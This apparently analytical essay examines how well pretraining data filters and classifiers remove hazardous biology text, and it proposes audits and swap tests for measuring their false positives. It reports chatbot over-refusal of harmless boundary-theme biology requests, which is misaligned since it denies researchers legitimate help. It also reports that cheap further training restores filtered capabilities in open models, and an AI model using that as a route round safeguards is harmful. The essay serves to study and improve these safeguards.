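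Four of the twelve have almost nothing to do with biology. One is a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, and another is a news report on oil prices during the pandemic. The third is a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. The fourth is a set of sentences for translation into French, one of them about drought monitoring. Most of the others are about ordinary medicine, including a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease and an article on combining antibiotics.

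The researchers found that non-technical articles about Covid-19 were a common false positive, and that most of the documents removed from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, probably should have stayed. The classifier may have misjudged translation exercises because it was trained only on English text. EleutherAI concludes that its filters "likely have high false-positive rates" and that ordinary engineering could improve them.

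The low threshold probably explains many of these errors, and the researchers could have tested that by also reading samples at a threshold of 0.5. Twelve printed documents cannot give an error rate, but they show what kind of harmless text is at risk of being flagged, which is more informative than a statement that the flagged samples looked correct.

The group released its models and filtering code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. That is understandable for text selected as hazardous, even if most of it is harmless. But an outsider who wants to study the removed pages, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4, would first have to run the filter again.

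### What developers disclose

Anthropic and EleutherAI published their filtering experiments, but developers reveal much less about the filters they use for the models they release. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. When EleutherAI reviewed developers' public statements in 2025, however, it found none that gave precise details of what they had filtered, how, how much, or how they had judged the result.

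OpenAI's account of its open-weight model of August 2025 is typical. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the company as saying it filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for EleutherAI's study, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which she attributed to competition and fear of copyright claims. Developers also have a safety reason to withhold some details, such as a full blocklist, which would show readers what the developer considers dangerous, but that reason doesn't apply to a filter's precision or the share of documents it removed.

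Disclosure had not improved much by November 2026, when the AI company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, with 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a safety chapter of about 40 pages, with sections on biological and chemical weapons. The report gives exact figures for Beam's behaviour, such as the 88.9% of harmful requests that it refused or redirected. It describes safety filtering in one paragraph, which covers duplicates, personal data and sexual content and leaves the detection of individual harms to future work. The filter deserves at least as much attention as the refusals in an open-weight model, because people who download the model can train it not to refuse.

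Researchers disclosed more about their filters in 2026, though mostly on less sensitive subjects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a keyword filter that removed text about AI itself, to test whether such text affects how models behave. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The researchers say they gave up precision for recall and that the filter is probably unsuitable for commercial training. They replaced the removed documents with random ones from the rest of the corpus, a simpler method than EleutherAI's search for similar but harmless text.

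*DETER* acknowledges a problem that the two filters of 2025 share. It used the same classifier to select training text and to define some of its tests, so the selection and those tests may have the same blind spots. It adds other collections of medical text as a partial check. It did not compare classifiers of different quality, so it leaves open how much false positives and missed topics affect the result.

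The UK AI Security Institute published a study of a filter with a much simpler rule, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The filter removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. It is much clearer whether a protein comes from a virus than whether an article is dangerous. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, and about as well on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models.

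However, further training on the removed virus families restored the lost performance, and it cost only about $80 in computing time even for the largest model. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing their models openly.

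## Where the moderation experience carries over to hazard filters and where it does not

If filters for hazardous knowledge fail in the same ways as moderation systems, they will respond to topic words more than to danger, and they will remove harmless text about defence, medicine and history first. Errors will be concentrated in small fields, while the overall figures look good. Labels will depend on how each labeller reads the definition, and unrecorded changes will make results hard to compare. Any of these five predictions could be wrong, and a developer who has kept the removed text could test them.

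### Topic words in place of danger

A classifier learns whatever separates its harmful examples from its harmless ones. The harmless biology papers that EleutherAI used largely avoided the hazardous topics, so the topic alone was often enough to tell the two groups apart. Perspective learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity in much the same way. This predicts that a filter will remove harmless documents about dangerous pathogens far more often than similar documents about other organisms, and equal removal rates would refute the prediction.

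A filter's builders could avoid this if they had a definition of danger that did not come down to a topic. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tried to write one. Fifteen experts in virology, biosecurity and related fields wrote 542 requests that someone might send to a chatbot, and reviewers had to agree on each request before including it. The requests fall into three tiers:

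| Tier | What it covers | Requests | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | A narrow set of the most dangerous subjects | 249 | Remove from training data and refuse, except for vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Answer verified scientists only |
| Related biology | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Answer everyone |

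The lowest tier includes ten "close-to-boundary" themes, with six requests each, which cover the safe parts of a risky subject. Technical details of past weapons programmes belong in the top tier, but anyone may ask about the programmes' history and diplomacy. The same terms occur in both tiers. The reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects, comes up in the top tier under pandemic potential and in the lowest tier under epidemiology, so a filter that checks only for the term will misclassify one of the two uses.

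These tiers classify questions, which are easier to classify than documents. A long review article may be harmless apart from one paragraph that belongs in the top tier. A chatbot can handle the middle tier by answering verified scientists and refusing everyone else, but a filter can only keep a text or remove it. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only top-tier material from training data.

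### The first harmless documents to go

A vaccine paper may name a dangerous virus in every paragraph and still be harmless because of its purpose or the details it leaves out. Both will be harder for a classifier to detect than a name, as was the case with Instagram's classifier and the breast cancer photographs. So if a developer gradually lowers the threshold, the first harmless documents to be filtered out should be papers on vaccines and treatments, defensive research and histories of weapons programmes. The developer can test this by sorting a sample of harmless documents by classifier score. The prediction is wrong if these kinds of document are no more common near the top than in the sample as a whole.

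Some chatbots already make this kind of mistake. Of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, refused the largest share of requests from the two upper tiers (96.4%), but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless requests. It wrongly refused about 34 of those 144 requests, and the refusals clustered in the boundary themes. If all 34 were in those themes, the model refused 57% of the boundary requests and none of the other 84. Marshall and colleagues conclude that its safeguards were too strict on the boundary themes, not across biology in general. That is fair, but vaccine researchers and historians of biological weapons work on those themes.

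Stricter safeguards do not always have this effect. Between May and July 2026, the share of upper-tier requests that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its handling of the harmless ones hardly changed.

### Forty per cent of a small field

Suppose a corpus of 400 million documents contains 200,000 harmless documents on virology. A filter removes 4 million documents, including 80,000 of the harmless virology ones. Those mistakes remove 40% of the harmless virology documents but raise the share of the corpus removed by only 0.02 percentage points, from 0.98% to 1.00%.

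We predict that in at least one small field, a filter's false-positive rate will be at least ten times its overall rate, with no visible change in general exam scores. In this example, the overall rate is at most about 1%, so the rate for virology is at least 40 times as high. The prediction is wrong if a developer measures the rate in each field and finds no such gap.

*DETER* provides some evidence from real models. Its researchers removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and measured how much worse the resulting model became at predicting correct answers to exam questions. These are the increases in loss for a model with about a billion parameters:

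| Method | General questions | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Removing individual tokens | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Removing documents and training against the most medical ones | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

Removing documents hardly affected performance on the general questions, but it harmed performance on biology about a third as much as on medicine. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed this. Some of the harm to biology would have occurred even with a perfect classifier, because models also learn biology from medical text. Removing individual tokens spares the rest of each document, but it harmed biology by about the same proportion.

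The third method, which *DETER* proposes, can make classifier errors more harmful. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting the highest-scoring removed documents. The model still learns as usual from any medical document the classifier misses, but when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, the model loses that document and may also train against it. The harm to biology was still only 14% of the harm to medicine, perhaps because the method uses just the top-scoring quarter of the removed text, where errors should be rarer. Developers may find the method attractive because undoing it took 20 times as much further training as undoing the document filter.

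Averages can also hide where a filter has its intended effect. Maiwald and colleagues used rank correlation to score how well their protein models predicted the effects of mutations. Removing viral proteins lowered their largest model's average score on viruses by 0.124. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Someone who read only the average might overestimate how much the filter had weakened the model's predictions for influenza.

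### A swap test for the virology documents

A *swap test* changes one thing in a document and checks whether the filter's verdict changes, much as Jigsaw's templates did with identity terms. For the invented corpus, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Virologists choose 300 harmless documents about dangerous human viruses at random.
2. They make a copy of each in which a harmless plant virus replaces the human one, with its host and symptoms changed to match.
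3. They make a second copy that names a different but equally dangerous human virus. This is a control, because rewriting can leave odd sentences that affect the score.
4. In a secure setting, they take 300 documents that experts have judged hazardous and make copies that keep the vocabulary but leave out the hazardous details. This way nobody has to write anything dangerous.
5. The filter scores every version.

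The filter should keep all the documents from the first three steps. If it removes 40% of the originals, 39% of the control copies and 4% of the plant versions, the name of the virus and the words that go with it account for most of the mistakes. In the fourth step, the filter should remove each original and keep its copy, and it must do both to get credit. A filter that detects only the topic will remove both documents and score close to zero, even though its recall is excellent. If the filter treats the plant and human versions alike and gets most of the pairs right, the prediction about topic words is wrong.

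### An audit of the removed text

The swap test can show why a filter makes mistakes, but the developer also has to count them in real text. A random sample of the whole corpus is nearly useless for this, because 1,000 documents would include, on average, half a harmless document on virology. The developer should sample the field directly:

1. Keep every removed document in secure storage, with its score and the version of the filter.
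2. Pick out the virology documents by something that the filter does not use, such as the journal or a library's subject heading.
3. Draw 400 at random from the removed virology documents and 400 from those that the filter kept.
4. Have two virologists judge each document against the written definition without knowing what the filter decided, and a third settle disagreements.
5. Scale the results up to the size of each group.

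Suppose the field also has 20,000 hazardous documents and the filter removes 19,000 of them. It has then removed 99,000 virology documents in total, 81% of them harmless. About 323 of the 400 sampled documents should be harmless, which gives an estimate of 80,000 wrong removals, plus or minus about 4,000.

The audit estimates the number of missed documents much less precisely. Of the 121,000 virology documents that the filter kept, 1,000 are hazardous, so the sample should include about three. Finding three would be consistent with anything from about 200 to 2,700 missed documents. Sampling more of the documents that scored just below the threshold would help, but it would not help with hazardous text that the classifier fails to recognise at all.

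Auditing 800 documents would cost little compared with pretraining. At 15 minutes per document, two readers would need 400 hours between them. At $100 an hour, that is $40,000, compared with the $476,000 computing contract that covered EleutherAI's pretraining runs. Each audit would cover only one field, but a developer could start with the fields most at risk, such as virology and toxicology.

### Readings of the definition and versions of the filter

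When Röttger and colleagues gave annotators different instructions for the same tweets, their agreement changed a great deal. Hazard labels are probably sensitive to instructions too. To test this, a developer could randomly divide virologists into two groups, give each group a different but reasonable wording of the same definition, and have everyone label the same 500 borderline documents. Two people from different groups should then disagree more often than two people from the same group. If they don't, wording matters less for hazard labels than it did for hate speech.

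Marshall and colleagues concede that their experts had to make subjective judgments about where the risk begins. Their benchmark can't show how often the experts disagreed, because it contains only requests on which they reached consensus.

The last prediction is that two versions of a filter will disagree about a fixed set of documents more often than two runs of the same version. Deployed safeguards already change this way. Marshall and colleagues retested four chatbots, including Gemini, after a few weeks. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on upper-tier requests fell by 15 points, and Grok 4.20's fell by 12. Only Claude Opus 4.8's stayed about the same. Each figure is based on ten runs of every request, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

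This prediction carries over only in part, because a finished model's training text is fixed, while a chatbot's operator can change its safeguards overnight. Only comparisons between one generation of models and the next are at risk. If a new model scores lower on a test of hazardous knowledge, outsiders need to know whether the developer changed the filter, the corpus or the test. The developer could score the same 10,000 documents with every version of the filter and publish the share of verdicts that changed.

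### Whether danger is easier to define than offence

There is good reason to expect less trouble with definitions for hazard filters than hate speech researchers had. A laboratory protocol works equally well whoever wrote it, and a scientist can test whether it works. In hate speech, the same reclaimed slur can be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another, and no experiment can settle whether a joke is rude. Hazard filters also have no exact counterpart to the problem of African American English, which hate speech classifiers often mislabeled as offensive.

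Maiwald and colleagues used a clear-cut rule for their protein filter. They defined its categories by the virus a protein comes from, in nested groups that run from all viruses down to influenza A. But the rule does not account for how dangerous a protein is, so the broadest filters also remove proteins from viruses that infect only bacteria.

Official lists have a similar weakness. The US government regulates certain dangerous pathogens and toxins as "select agents", and it is easy to check whether a text names one. But only 82 of the 249 top-tier requests in BioTIER concern a listed agent. Many of the others are about methods that apply to any pathogen, or about getting around regulations. A filter based on the list would therefore miss most of what these experts consider most dangerous, and would still remove harmless papers on anthrax.

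### Labels from experts

Crowd workers labelled most of the tweets in the hate speech datasets, but developers can ask weapons experts to label hazardous text. Anthropic did something close to this with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency's staff spent a year testing Anthropic's models and supplied a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. On hundreds of invented prompts, the resulting classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

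The test is weaker evidence about false positives than it seems. All the errors were misses, so the 3.8% error rate on all prompts and the 5.2% miss rate on harmful prompts count the same errors, which means that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of them. If fewer than 1% of real conversations were harmful, most of that classifier's flags on them would be wrong.

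In use, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic reports that it worked well overall, and that a second system, which reads several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. This was still the mistake described in the first prediction, and it happened even though leading experts had written the list of signs. Experts can judge a few hundred examples well, but the classifier has to generalise from those examples to text the experts never saw.

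Accurate labels may also matter less for safety than the moderation cases suggest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that a filter based on poor labels could still be highly effective if the researchers lowered its threshold and had enough computing power for pretraining. But lowering the threshold increases recall and reduces precision, so the filter also removes more harmless text.

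### When a miss could cost millions of lives

Platforms can tolerate some rude comments, but a developer may reasonably accept many wrong removals to avoid helping someone cause a pandemic. Let H be the cost of keeping a hazardous document, C the cost of removing a harmless one, and p the probability that a document is hazardous. Removing it has the lower expected cost if p·H > (1 − p)·C, or

p > C / (C + H).

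If missing a hazardous document is 99 times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one, the developer should remove every document with more than a 1% probability of being hazardous. EleutherAI's threshold of 0.0105 would be right for a ratio of about 94 to 1, if its classifier's scores were accurate probabilities.

This is a strong argument for a low threshold, but it can justify removing too much. If a miss is a million times as bad as a wrongful removal, the formula implies removing anything with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being hazardous, which could include most of biology. The formula assumes that each document alone determines whether someone can build a weapon, when the same information may appear in many others. C may also be large, because a model that knows less about viruses is less useful for developing vaccines.

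The formula also needs a score that estimates the probability of danger. If the score mainly measures the topic, lowering the threshold removes more pandemic news without necessarily catching more hazardous text. Among the chatbots, even the four models that refused the most upper-tier requests answered up to 83% of those in one top-tier theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every request in that theme.

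### Whether other text can replace what the filter removes

Most facts in biology appear in many documents, so a model can lose some of these and still learn the fact. If a filter has a 40% chance of removing each harmless document, a fact that appears in five documents has a 0.4⁵, or about 1%, chance of disappearing. A fact that appears in only one has a 40% chance. Filtering is therefore much more likely to erase new and specialised findings than textbook knowledge. The 1% figure holds only if the removals are independent, but documents about the same rare virus share vocabulary, so a filter that removes one will probably remove the others.

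Developers can replace the filtered text with other scientific text, as EleutherAI did. But 80,000 papers on cell biology will not teach a model the virology that the filter removed, so developers should choose replacements from the same field as the removed text and check whether enough harmless text remains in each field.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately accepted many false positives. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic had found in testing that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards, and over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the rules that its classifiers apply. In Anthropic's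 own tests, this reduced the number of biology questions going to the older model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there.

Those users knew that a safeguard had stopped their questions. If a pretraining filter has removed two-fifths of harmless virology, a virologist gets a poor answer and cannot tell whether the filter caused it. Researchers whose papers were removed don't know about the removal either, so nobody appeals. Platforms learned of many mistakes through appeals, but a filter's developer has to find them through audits.

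Even after the developer finds such a mistake, it remains in the finished model until someone trains the model again, though not necessarily from scratch. Further training restored the protein models' performance on viruses with little compute, and Maiwald and colleagues found that it made one of the smaller models only slightly worse at other proteins. A developer could also train a language model further on wrongly removed papers. But EleutherAI's filtered models did not fully recover under such training. Mistakes may be harder for the developer to repair when the filter is more durable against attackers. It would take less compute to give the model the missing papers along with the question.
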